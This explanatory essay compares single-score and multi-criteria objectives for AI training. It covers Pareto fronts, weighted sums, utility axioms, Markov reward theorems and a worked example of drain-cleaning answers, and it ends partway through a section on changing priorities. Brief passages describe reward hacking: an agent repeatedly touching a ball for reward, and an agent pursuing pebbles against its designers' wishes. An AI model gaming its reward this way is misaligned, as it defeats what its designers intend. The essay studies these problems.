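# Multi-criteria versus single-scalar objectives for AI systems with uncertain goals and methods

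## What a single score and a set of separate criteria are

People who build an AI system have to specify what counts as doing well in a form that a machine can use. One way is to give every possible action or answer a single score, where the highest score is best. Researchers call this a scalar objective, because a scalar is one number, while a vector is an ordered list of numbers. Another way is to give a separate score for each criterion, and to leave the scores uncombined for part or all of the process. A criterion is one respect in which people judge an outcome or an answer, such as its usefulness or its safety.

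*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a reservoir with a hydro-electric plant. Its operators want to generate power, supply enough water to the farms downstream, and avoid floods. These goals conflict because keeping water back for the irrigation season raises the lake, and with it the risk of a flood. An engineer who wants one score gives the control system points for power, subtracts points for every time step in which the farms go short, and sets a large penalty for a flood. The engineer then runs the system and adjusts the numbers repeatedly until its behaviour seems acceptable. An engineer who keeps the criteria separate has the system work out a range of operating plans, records how each plan affects power, irrigation and flood risk, and lets the local council pick one.

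### Objectives, rewards and training

An objective is what the designers want the system to bring about. A reward is the number that a learning system receives during training and learns to increase. Designers hope that a higher reward means more of the objective, but nothing guarantees it.

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that use rewards to change behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes an agent that observes its situation and chooses an action using its policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. The agent then receives a reward, and the training algorithm changes the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect. In a neural network, the policy depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. A common technique repeatedly estimates which small change to each parameter would raise the expected reward, then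 makes that change. For a language model, the action is an answer. One widely used procedure, the starting point for *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), samples a group of answers to the same question and scores each one. It subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the spread of the scores. Answers that scored above the average become more likely, and those below it become less likely. The score is the only information about an answer's quality that the procedure uses.

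A program can produce the score by checking a mathematical result or running a piece of code. For qualities that no program can check, developers usually train a second network, called a reward model, on human judgments of answers and use it to produce the score. Halpern (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, points out that common methods of this kind compress people's preferences about a model's behaviour into a single signal meant to apply to everyone. So the score a model receives may already combine several criteria and several people's preferences.

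### Four answers to one question

Suppose a user asks an assistant how to clear a blocked drain with household chemicals. The assistant could give four answers, and a grader scores each from 0 to 10 on usefulness and on safety. Answer A gives a complete recipe with almost no warning about fumes, and scores 9 for usefulness and 2 for safety. Answer B explains a milder method with some warnings (5, 5). Answer C advises against chemicals and suggests a plumber (2, 9). Answer D explains the same method as B, but less clearly and with fewer warnings (4, 4).

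B beats D on both usefulness and safety, so anybody who cares about both should prefer B, however they weigh the two. An option dominates another when it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, so B dominates D. Neither option dominates the other when A is compared with B, or B with C, because each is better on one criterion and worse on the other. The options that no other option dominates make up the Pareto front, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Here the front is A, B and C.

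The Pareto front is a shortlist that leaves out dominated options. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) shows that this is safe under any rule that always counts an improvement on one criterion, with no loss on the others, as an improvement overall, because such a rule will prefer the dominating option. The survey adds that it is hard to think of a sensible rule that violates this condition. With many criteria and many possible policies, the Pareto set may still become too large to learn or store, as *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. Even a small set leaves open which of its members to choose.

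Choosing from a shortlist requires an aggregation rule, which turns the results on several criteria into one number or one decision. The most common is the weighted sum, which multiplies each mark by its criterion's weight and adds the results. If usefulness has a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and safety has weight 1 − *w*, answer A scores 9*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 7*w*, and answer C scores 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 7*w*. B scores 5 and D scores 4 whatever the weight, since each has the same mark on both criteria.

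| Answer | Usefulness | Safety | Sum at *w* = 0.2 | Sum at *w* = 0.5 | Sum at *w* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 7.6 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

C has the highest weighted sum when *w* is below 0.5, A has the highest when *w* is above 0.5, and the two tie at 0.5. B never ranks first, even though no other option dominates it. D can score higher than A when *w* is low or higher than C when *w* is high, but it never scores higher than B.

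A weight fixes how much one point on a criterion adds to the total, so it means something only together with the scale of the marks. If the grader marked safety out of 100 instead of 10, the same weights would make safety dominate the total. Sometimes the situation determines the weights, as in Roijers and colleagues' example of a mine that yields several minerals, where the weights are the market prices per kilo. A weighted sum also allows compensation, which means that a good result on one criterion can make up for a bad result on another. At *w* = 0.8, answer A wins despite a safety mark of 2 because its usefulness mark makes up for it.

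Researchers can trace the same kind of front by comparing trained models instead of single answers. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) tuned Qwen3 and Gemma3 models on pairs of responses to risky prompts, with separate labels for which response was more helpful and which was less harmful. It repeated the training at five weights between 0.2 and 0.8 and plotted how each resulting model did on both criteria. Each point on such a plot is a separate model with its own behavior, so choosing a weight amounts to choosing which model to release.

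### Uncertainty about ends and uncertainty about means

The marks and the weight in the table are assumed to be right, but in practice people may doubt either. Hayes and colleagues give an example that separates the two doubts. A household robot has smashed a vase, and its owner asks why it did not swerve. If the robot has learned only one overall value, it can report that swerving would have lowered that value by 3.451, from which the owner learns almost nothing. If it keeps its criteria separate, it can report that swerving would have cut the chance of hitting the vase almost to zero but raised the chance of running into the family dog by 0.5%.

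The owner can now say specifically what the robot got wrong. It may have overestimated the danger to the dog, which is a mistake about how actions lead to results. Uncertainty about means is not knowing which actions bring about the ends, or whether the measures in use capture this correctly. Alternatively, the estimate may have been right but the weights wrong, because the owner would gladly have accepted a 0.5% risk of a harmless bump to save the vase. Uncertainty about ends is not knowing which criteria matter or how much each should count.

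Both kinds of doubt can affect the answers about the drain. Doubt about *w*, or about whether the table should include another criterion such as honesty, concerns ends. Doubt about the marks concerns means. For example, C may have received a 9 for safety because the grader gives high marks to anything resembling a refusal, even though a user left without advice may mix bleach with acid.

The safety mark is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal, which is that nobody gets hurt. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". They distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure too far does nothing for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. Reward hacking is when a learning system raises its measured reward in a way that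 lowers or ignores what the reward was meant to track. In Murphy's football example, an agent that earns extra reward for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

### Where the merging happens

Designers can merge criteria in the training signal, in the evaluation of a finished system, or at the moment of choice.

Most training merges the separate scores before updating the model. With equal weights the four answers score 5.5, 5, 5.5 and 4, and the average is 5. Under the group procedure A and C become more likely, D becomes less likely, and B, which scores exactly the average, gets no push either way. The update doesn't reflect that A and C earned their 5.5 in opposite ways. The merging is easier to see in some set-ups than in others. *STAGE* (2026), a paper on training language models for many preferences at once, uses two versions as baselines, both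 with 15 criteria. In one, an automatic scorer is told to combine all 15 into a single mark from 1 to 5, so the weights can't be identified. In the other, the scorer returns 15 separate marks and a formula gives each a weight of 1/15. Developers of large models also merge scores. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a review of training methods, the recipe for the model Kimi k1.5 combines rewards that a program can check, a learned reward model and a reward for length, with an explicit weight.

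When a system is evaluated after training, merging the criteria into one score affects what people believe about it. Liang and colleagues report separate results alongside an overall average. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to answer science questions correctly and in a required format, and its overall average rose from 43.6 to 69.3. But on GPQA, the harder of the two question sets, its share of correct answers fell from 33.9% to 31.9%. The gain on that set came from the format, which the model got right 88% of the time, up from 48%. A reader who saw only the average would have concluded that the model had become much better at science.

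The last opportunity is the moment of choice, when the system is already running. Liang and colleagues use this approach, training one policy for each reward, plus one that captures failure on any of them, all inside a single network. As the model writes, the system adds up what these policies favour for each next fragment of text, using weights that an operator can change without retraining. The mixture also generates the sample answers during training, so some weights are already in use by then. *Adaptive Alignment* (2024) proposes storing a set of finished policies from the Pareto front and switching between them as the user's preferences change, without further training. Roijers and colleagues describe a public transport planner that has to balance travel time against pollution. If pollution has a market price that changes daily, the planner can prepare a set of policies in advance and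 pick the one that suits the day's price. If a new railway line would block a beautiful view, a committee can look at the actual alternatives and choose one without specifying any weights.

Even with separate criteria, an agent still has to choose. The assistant will send the user one answer about the drain. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) point out in *Alignment by Socialization* that when an agent must both finish a task and follow rules of conduct, the second objective does not settle what to do when the two conflict. Roijers and colleagues go further and argue that somebody always combines the values into one before a policy runs, even if only in the user's head. This is a little too strong if it means that somebody always computes a total, since a person can compare options on safety first and look at usefulness only to break ties. But it is hard to dispute that the criteria have to be merged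 into one decision, so the remaining disagreement is about where the merging happens, by what rule, and who can see and change the rule.

A reader of Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert's *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* asked whether a list of values plus a formula for combining them was just ordinary single-objective learning with a more complicated objective. One of the writers replied that in their own work the agent combined the values when it selected an action, not when it received its reward. The reader had already said that he thought one merged objective would not let a person inspect the separate values or change the formula while the system runs. Hayes and colleagues care who that person is. An engineer who fixes the reservoir's reward in advance is guessing at a government's preferences, and they think engineers should not hold that power in decisions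 of any importance.

### The main positions

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, in *Reward is Enough* (2021), hold that maximising a reward, which they take to be a single number, is sufficient for intelligence. Their view is close to the older reward hypothesis that every goal amounts to maximising one cumulative reward. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that the reward should be a vector, with one entry for each objective. Advocates of constraints set a minimum for some criteria and maximise another among the options that pass. If safety must score at least 4 and usefulness is maximised, the assistant sends answer B. Under strict priority, which theorists call lexicographic ordering, a lower criterion counts only between options that tie on the higher one, and with safety on top the assistant sends answer C. Others keep the idea of one correct score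 but have the agent treat it as unknown and learn about it from people. Halpern uses social choice theory, the study of voting and other ways to turn many preferences into one decision, to merge many people's judgments. Brennan and colleagues would let the agent learn its trade-offs from experience in an environment where humans supply the rewards. For high-stakes cases, *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) calls for reports that show the trade-offs between objectives, and for constraints or strict priorities wherever one value must not give way to another.

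## The case for a single score

People who favour a single score agree that an assistant should be useful, safe and honest, but they think one number can represent all of this, including how much usefulness the designers would give up for a little more safety. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, stated the idea in its most general form in 2004. His reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examines this claim.

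A plan's expected score is the average of its possible scores, each weighted by its probability. If a plan for the reservoir earns 100 points in nine years out of ten and loses 500 in the tenth because of a flood, its expected score is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40 points a year. A cautious plan that earns 50 every year is better by this measure. A single score can therefore handle uncertainty about an action's outcome without special difficulty, because the average includes the probabilities.

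### One reward and many abilities

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) make the related claim that perception, memory, language, social skill and the other abilities of intelligent beings can all arise from maximising one reward in a rich enough environment. A squirrel that only tries to reduce its hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them, and mislead other animals that might steal them. A kitchen robot that earns reward only for cleanliness has to tell clean forks from dirty ones, and would do better if it could also encourage children to make less mess.

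The main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go. Earlier researchers had divided the game into openings, shape, tactics and endgames, set a different objective for each, and found it very hard to fit the parts together. AlphaZero received a reward of 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It found new openings and learned to balance attack against defence, although nobody had scored it on either. A program with a separate objective for each skill also needs a way to decide which skill matters at a given moment, whereas AlphaZero could choose whichever move made winning more likely.

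Go is a favourable case for a single score, though, because everyone agrees on what counts as a win and a computer can check it exactly. The designers knew what the goal was and could measure it accurately. Silver and colleagues also think that the choice of reward may make little difference to how intelligent an agent becomes. For example, an agent that earns a point for every round pebble it collects might learn to understand tides, persuade people to help, and build a pebble-collecting corporation. This supports their claim about abilities, but the agent would still pursue pebbles even if its designers wanted something else.

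Silver and colleagues briefly discuss whether a reward can express what designers want. They say that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and a preference for or against risk. When people can recognise a good result but not define it, they can supply the reward directly, for instance with a thumbs-up. Silver and colleagues list multi-objective learning among several special cases, and argue that solving the general problem also solves the special cases, while a solution to a special case usually doesn't generalise.

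No weighted sum selects answer B about the blocked drain, but other single scores can. If the designers score each answer by the lower of its two marks, A and C get 2, D gets 4 and B gets 5, so B wins. Designers can turn any complete ranking of a finite list of options into a single score by numbering the ranks. Those rank numbers don't determine how much risk to accept, for example whether a certain D is better than an even chance of B or C.

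### How preferences become a utility

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about choice under risk. As the History of Economic Thought Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern* explains, they started from a person's preferences between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and derived the value of each outcome. If those preferences satisfy four axioms, then each outcome has a number, its utility, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

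Completeness means that for any two lotteries, the person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Being just as happy with an apple as with a banana counts as finding them equally good, but having no view on how they compare does not. Transitivity means that if the person likes lottery A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, they also like A at least as much as C.

Independence means that mixing two options with the same third possibility doesn't change which one is preferred. In Bowling and colleagues' example, a person who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate. Continuity means that for any three outcomes ranked best, middle and worst, a gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one at some probability.

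The household robot that smashed a vase shows how these axioms produce a utility. Suppose its designer cares about three outcomes: in A the robot damages nothing, in B it smashes the vase, and in C it runs into the dog. The designer prefers A to B and B to C. Peterson, in *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem*, begins the construction with the best and worst prizes, here A and C, so we set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. By continuity, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. If the designer is indifferent between B for certain and an 80% chance of A with a 20% chance of C, then u(B) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

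The robot can now compare its options. If it drives straight on, it will smash the vase, an outcome with a utility of 0.8. If it swerves, it will save the vase but have a 0.5% chance of hitting the dog, so the expected utility is 0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × 0 = 0.995. It should swerve, as it should whenever the risk to the dog is below 20%.

Independence extends this to lotteries over all three outcomes. Take a plan with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of B. Since the designer regards B as equally good as the 80/20 gamble, the gamble can replace B without making the plan better or worse. The plan then gives an 88% chance of A (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8) and a 12% chance of C, so its expected utility is 0.88. Every lottery can be reduced in this way to an overall chance of the best outcome, and the designer prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

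The scale from 0 to 1 is arbitrary, and values of 0, 80 and 100 would work equally well. A utility of 0.8 for a broken vase represents only which gambles the designer would accept in its place, not that the broken vase is 80% as good as an intact one.

The mathematics is settled. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote the proof in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step, and verified that the utility exists and is unique apart from the choice of scale. The axioms have been more controversial. The History of Economic Thought Website's *The Early Debates* recounts that the lack of an independence axiom in the original statement troubled early commentators, and Bowling and colleagues note that many people at first thought the axiom implausible.

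Applying the theorem to an AI system takes further steps. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had in mind objective chances, such as those of a fair coin, which a robot in a living room seldom knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that the formalism also allows the probabilities to be read as degrees of belief, as many later theorists read them. The theorem covers only one person's preferences, although the economist John Harsanyi later extended the approach to groups. It also takes those preferences as given, so it doesn't remove a designer's uncertainty about ends, such as whether the break-even risk to the dog is 20% or 2%.

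### From a utility to a reward

A utility applies to a whole course of events, but a learning agent usually gets its reward step by step. Bowling and colleagues worked out when designers can convert a utility into stepwise rewards. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries over histories, where a history is the full record of what the agent observed and did. If these preferences satisfy the four axioms, every history has a utility, and the reward for each step can be the change in utility it brings. Suppose the utility of the history so far starts at 0 and moves to 0.3, then 0.2, then 0.8. The rewards are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.6, which add up to 0.8, the utility of the whole history.

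The four axioms guarantee that some reward exists for a goal. But the right reward for a step may depend on everything that happened before it, so an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute it. Much of reinforcement learning assumes a simpler Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward exists for a goal if and only if the goal also satisfies a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference.

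This axiom concerns what happens to a preference when the same step comes before both options. Let *t* be a step, and let *g* and *h* be two ways in which events could continue after it. The preference for "*t*, then *g*" over "*t*, then *h*" has to be γ(*t*) times as strong as the preference for *g* over *h* on their own, where γ(*t*) is a number from 0 to 1 that belongs to the step. The utility then takes the form

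u(*t*, then *h*) = r(*t*) + γ(*t*) × u(*h*),

where r(*t*) is the reward for the step. If γ is 1, later events count in full. If it is 0.9 they count for a tenth less, and if it is 0 they don't count at all. An earlier step can therefore weaken a preference about what follows, or cancel it, but can never reverse it.

Some ordinary goals do involve a reversal. Suppose a tutoring program should illustrate an idea with a different example in each of two lessons, and it has one example about trains and one about cakes. The better example for the second lesson is whichever one the first lesson didn't use. No reward that depends only on the current lesson can express this. The designers can fix the problem by including a record of the previous example in what the program observes, so that the latest step contains everything the reward depends on. Bowling and colleagues cite earlier work that fixes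 a case of the same form this way.

Risk aversion can cause the same problem. In one of their examples, an agent first receives 0 or 1 points at random, then chooses whether to take 0 or 1 more. Its designer subtracts a penalty for variance, a measure of how widely the totals spread. If the two first results are equally likely, an agent that always takes the extra point averages 1.5 points with a variance of 0.25, while an agent that takes it only after receiving 0 always ends with 1. The second policy is better if the penalty exceeds 2 points per unit of variance. That policy depends on the first result, so a reward for the latest step alone cannot produce it unless the agent's observation includes that result. Silver and colleagues' claim that a scalar reward can represent risk aversion is therefore true only under some assumptions about what the reward can depend on.

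Bowling and colleagues show that when a goal meets the five axioms, a suitable reward exists, and they give an efficient algorithm for constructing it from the preferences. They do not show that all goals meet the axioms, and they decline to call the reward hypothesis simply true or false. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* proves that some natural multi-objective and risk-averse tasks have no scalar Markov reward, and presents this as a refutation. The two papers' proofs are compatible, since any such task must break at least one of the axioms. The remaining dispute is whether a goal that breaks them is defective or the axioms are too narrow. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that anyone who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to fit all five axioms, and should ask whether that is appropriate.

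### Training, transparency and accountability

Designers who doubt the axioms may still want a single score because it makes training simpler. A single score gives one direction in which to move each parameter. With separate scores for usefulness and safety, changing a parameter may raise one and lower the other, but the training program must still settle on one value for that parameter.

This shows that every update has to settle conflicts between criteria, but not that designers must settle them all in advance with one formula. Liang and colleagues' mixture of policies leaves the weights adjustable after training. Designers can also maximise one reward subject to limits on the others, and Bowling and colleagues cite work by Szepesvári (2020) showing that designers generally can't solve such problems by converting them into ordinary single-reward problems.

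Another argument is that a stated score exposes its trade-offs. The reservoir engineer who writes a formula has to decide how many units of power are worth one flood, and a farmer downstream can read the figure and object to it. A committee that chooses among several plans may never say how much of one goal it would give up for another. This is a good argument for explicit formulas, but many single scores aren't calculated that way. Nobody could recover the weights behind the overall mark in the STAGE baseline, and a reward model that learns overall scores is similarly opaque. To expose a trade-off, designers need a formula with visible weights, which requires measuring each criterion separately.

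The best-known argument about accountability comes from the economics of the firm. In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, Jensen (2001) argues that maximising in more than one dimension is logically impossible, so purposeful behaviour requires a single-valued objective. For a company, he proposes total market value. Stakeholder theorists instead want managers to serve employees, customers and communities as well as investors. Jensen objects that they don't say how to trade these interests off, so managers can't measure their performance and nobody can hold them to account.

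The drain example illustrates his worry. An assistant told only to be useful and safe could defend answer A as the most useful, B as balanced, or C as the safest. Only D would be plainly wrong. An agent with several criteria and no rule for choosing between them can justify almost anything, and advocates of separate criteria need to answer this objection.

The answer doesn't have to be a single number, however. If the rule is to send the most useful answer that scores at least 4 for safety, the assistant should send B, and anyone can check whether it did. Jensen is right that no answer is best on both criteria, but accountability requires a rule that others can check, and a minimum standard is such a rule. His economic case is also conditional, since he says that maximising market value maximises social welfare when there are no monopolies or externalities, which are effects on outsiders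 that prices leave out. A factory that pollutes a river can raise its market value while making the town worse off. An AI system's score can have the same defect when its designers don't know everything it should include.

### The axioms that opponents reject

Few people object to transitivity, and Bowling and colleagues say that no coherent goal can involve circular preferences. Completeness is more controversial. Abel and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who discusses whether values such as happiness and justice can be compared at all, and they wonder what common currency could measure both a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality doesn't require completeness, because rationality governs only the judgments a person actually makes. Most decision theorists nevertheless want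 incomplete preferences to be coherently extendible, meaning that a person could fill in the gaps without breaking any other requirement. Defenders of completeness also make the money pump argument, which holds that an agent with gaps in its preferences may accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off.

Opponents of independence often point to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate the axiom. Limits on an average can violate it too. A taxi company that wants the fastest plan with an accident risk of at most 1% will prefer a slow plan with no risk to a fast plan with a 2% risk. But if a coin flip decides whether the taxi follows the chosen plan or stays parked, the fast plan's average risk falls to 1%, and the company prefers it to the slow one. Adding the same alternative to both plans has reversed the preference, which independence forbids.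 Defenders of independence can reply that the company's rule is at fault, since the fast plan is just as dangerous whenever the taxi uses it.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented that people's everyday choices also depart from the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of people pursuing it. That reply is reasonable when a designer states a goal after careful thought, but less reassuring when a reward model learns from thousands of quick human judgments, because those judgments are themselves behaviour and may not fit any single utility function.

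Continuity fails for a designer who would accept no risk to the dog, however small, to save a vase. For this designer, no gamble between an undamaged home and an injured dog is exactly as good as a broken vase. Hausner showed in 1953 that preferences satisfying the other three axioms still have a utility, but it may have to be a list of numbers instead of one.

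## The case for keeping criteria separate

If some preferences can only be represented by a list of numbers, designers could give the learning agent its reward as a list. Vamplew and eleven co-authors propose this in *Scalar reward is not enough*, their reply to Silver and colleagues. They grant that an agent could acquire knowledge, or learn to imitate others, by maximising one number. But they argue that weighting criteria and adding them up prevents an agent from finding some trade-offs, and that an agent which learns about each criterion separately can adapt when priorities change. They add that animals regulate several drives, and that maximising one number is risky in a powerful system.

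These arguments have different kinds of support. The limit on weights is a theorem, though its conditions matter a great deal. The argument about changing priorities combines a simple logical point with an open question about the resources required. The comparison with animals is an analogy, and the warning about powerful systems is a conjecture.

### Trade-offs that no weight selects

In the drain example, no choice of weights gives answer B the highest score. The weighted sums for A and C always add up to 11, so the higher of the two is at least 5.5, while B always scores 5. Yet a designer who wants every answer to be fairly useful and fairly safe may well consider B the best of the four.

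On a graph with usefulness on one axis and safety on the other, the straight line from A at (9, 2) to C at (2, 9) passes through (5.5, 5.5). B, at (5, 5), lies just inside that line, in a dent in the Pareto front, so a weighted sum never selects it or any other option in a dent. If B had scored 6 on both criteria, it would have been beyond the line and won at every weight between 3/7 and 4/7.

Nobody disputes this mathematics, but how often a good compromise lies in a dent depends on the task. Even when suitable weights exist, they can be hard to find because a small change in them can change behaviour a lot, as when the assistant switches from C to A at *w* = 0.5. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley report in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that, in their work on avoiding side effects, some problems took much more tuning with a single-objective agent than with a multi-objective one.

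Defenders of weighted sums have a good reply. If the assistant flips a coin and sends A on heads and C on tails, its average marks are (5.5, 5.5), which beat B on both criteria. So if the assistant may randomise, B is dominated, and a method that never selects it loses nothing.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove that if policies may choose at random, every undominated policy maximises some weighted sum of the criteria. Mixing two policies can produce any average result on the line between theirs, so the set of reachable results is convex. The guarantee no longer holds if a policy must always do the same thing in the same situation. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, under any rule that counts every improvement in the average results, the best policy mixes at most as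 many fixed policies as there are criteria, so at most two for usefulness and safety. The argument applies to language models in particular, since they usually pick their words partly at random.

A practical problem remains at *w* = 0.5, where A, C and every mixture of the two score 5.5, so the weight doesn't determine which mixture training will produce. Qiu and colleagues prefer the Tchebycheff (or Chebyshev) rule, which measures how far each criterion falls short of its best attainable value, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and makes the largest result as small as possible. In the drain example, the best attainable mark is 9 on both criteria. Ignoring a tiny constant in the formula, a weight of 0.6 on usefulness and 0.4 on safety leads the assistant to send A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time. If the assistant can't randomise and the weights are equal, it sends B. The rule improves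 on the weighted sum but still gives each policy a single score.

### Average results and average value

A coin flip between A and C gives half of users a recipe with almost no warning about fumes and the other half advice to call a plumber. The results are balanced only on average across many users, whereas B gives every user a balanced answer.

Whether this matters depends on the order of two operations, averaging the results and valuing them. Let *r* be the list of results on each criterion, *u* the rule that gives this list a value, and E the average over everything that may happen. Averaging each criterion first and then applying the rule gives *u*(E[*r*]), which researchers call scalarised expected returns. Applying the rule to each possible list first and then averaging the values gives E[*u*(*r*)], which they call expected scalarised returns.

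For a weighted sum the order makes no difference. It does for a rule that values an answer by the lower of its two marks:

| Policy | Average marks | Value of average results | Average value of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | (9, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| Always B | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 |
| Always C | (2, 9) | 2 | 2 |
| Coin flip between A and C | (5.5, 5.5) | 5.5 | 2 |

The coin flip comes first in one column and ties for last in the other. In a starker example from Roijers and colleagues, one policy averages 50% more than its rival on each objective, yet its combined value is zero in every run.

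Each order suits some situations. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) describes a company whose servers process large numbers of videos a day. The company cares about average power use, speed and delay, so it should value the average results. A patient who will have a treatment once cares about the value of that one outcome. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) notes that most research on multi-objective planning and learning values the average results. Hayes and Verstraeten complain in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) that the field has largely overlooked problems like the patient's.

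An assistant's developer is in the position of the video company, and the assistant's users are more like the patient. The developer could truthfully report an average safety mark of 5.5 while half the users received an answer marked 2. This is a strong objection to relying on averages, though a user who really does value answers by a weighted sum with equal weights should still prefer the coin flip to B. The objection works against weighted sums but not against other single scores. For example, a designer who scores each answer by its lower mark would choose B using a single score.

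Mertens and colleagues also show that keeping criteria separate doesn't guarantee a balanced result. They simulated a firm in which three workers of different skill levels share three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance, and they treated each worker's dose as a separate criterion. A policy trained on the average value of each month's results rotated the workers and kept everyone's monthly dose close to the limit. A policy trained on the value of the average results protected the two more skilled workers at the third's expense.

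Doses can also do harm within a single day, so Mertens and colleagues trained another policy on daily, monthly and long-run harm together. It put the least skilled worker on the most toxic task even more often. The experiment was small, with three training runs per method, and they present it as an illustration. The likely cause of the result is their rule, which turned each worker's dose into a value and added up the three values, so gains for two workers could compensate for harm to the third.

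### What a single reward can express

Weighted sums also mark the boundary in a theorem about which tasks a designer can express with one scalar Markov reward, meaning a reward that depends only on the latest step. The theorem comes from *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), which counts a task as expressed only if the reward ranks all policies in the same order as the task does. A looser standard would require only that the desired policy comes out best, but that would make the question trivial, because such a reward exists for any policy that acts on the current situation without randomising. Skalse and Abate choose the stricter standard because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so the reward should also rank imperfect policies correctly.

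They first consider tasks with several rewards, and prove that one Markov reward can replace them only if the task amounts to maximising a weighted sum. Maximising whichever criterion has the lowest average result does not meet this condition, unless the same criterion is always the lowest. In the drain example, A and C are each worth 2 by this standard, and a coin flip between them is worth 5.5. But the flip's expected reward is halfway between the rewards of A and C, so no reward can rank it above both. Strict priorities and minimum standards also fail to meet the condition, except in degenerate cases.

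Skalse and Abate's second class is tasks that involve caution about risk. An agent that maximises expected reward will turn down a certain 5 for an even chance of 11 or nothing, because the gamble averages 5.5. A designer who prefers the certain 5 could fix this one choice by lowering the reward for the better outcome from 11 to 8. Skalse and Abate prove that no such fix works in general. If a second Markov reward ranks all possible histories in the same order as the first, its totals can differ from the first's only by a change of scale and an added constant, and neither change makes the agent more cautious. The proof assumes that each step counts at least half as much as the one before.

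As with Bowling and colleagues' variance penalty, the best choice may depend on the rewards the agent has already received. There are exceptions in environments where the agent can reach each situation by only one route, because its past can then be inferred from its current situation. But the designer would need to know the environment in detail to use these exceptions.

Skalse and Abate call the third class modal tasks, because they concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. An example is the instruction that a robot should always be able to return to its starting point. The robot can obey without ever going back. For one building, a designer could list the rooms with no way back and penalise the robot for entering them. But no single reward works in every building, because the robot may be able to get back from a room in one building but not from the same room in another.

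Much of this changes if the reward may depend on history. The designer can let the agent observe its running total on each criterion, give no reward until the end, and then give a reward equal to the value of the final totals. Mertens and colleagues cite a construction by Cai and colleagues (2023) showing that a scalar reward can then lead to the same best policy as the original task, provided the task is to maximise the average value of results. That covers the cautious agent, whose designer values each total before averaging. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley accept that this is possible but object that learning is slow when all the reward comes at the end, and that an agent that already tracks the separate totals might as well learn from them directly.

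Basing reward on history doesn't help a designer who values average results. However much the agent remembers, the expected reward of the coin flip stays halfway between the rewards for A and C. The designer could treat a thousand conversations as one long episode and reward the assistant at the end for the lower of the two averages, but the assistant would then have to track results across users. Basing reward on history doesn't solve the modal tasks either. Two robots may have identical histories, and so receive the same reward, even though the door behind one of them has locked.

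These theorems are sound, but not all of them support keeping criteria separate. The cautious agent in the example has only one criterion, and the difficulty is how to value its total reward. Adding more rewards and weighting them would not help. Skalse and Abate also leave open how much worse an agent would do with the nearest available scalar reward, which practitioners would most want to know.

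### When priorities change

An assistant trained with equal weights learns that A and C both score 5.5. Suppose its developer decides that safety should count for 80% of the score. C now scores more than twice as high as A, but an assistant that saw only the totals can't tell which is better without trying both answers again. An assistant that learned the separate marks can calculate the new totals immediately. It can also learn which policies would suit other priorities while acting on its current ones, which Vamplew and colleagues call multi-policy learning.

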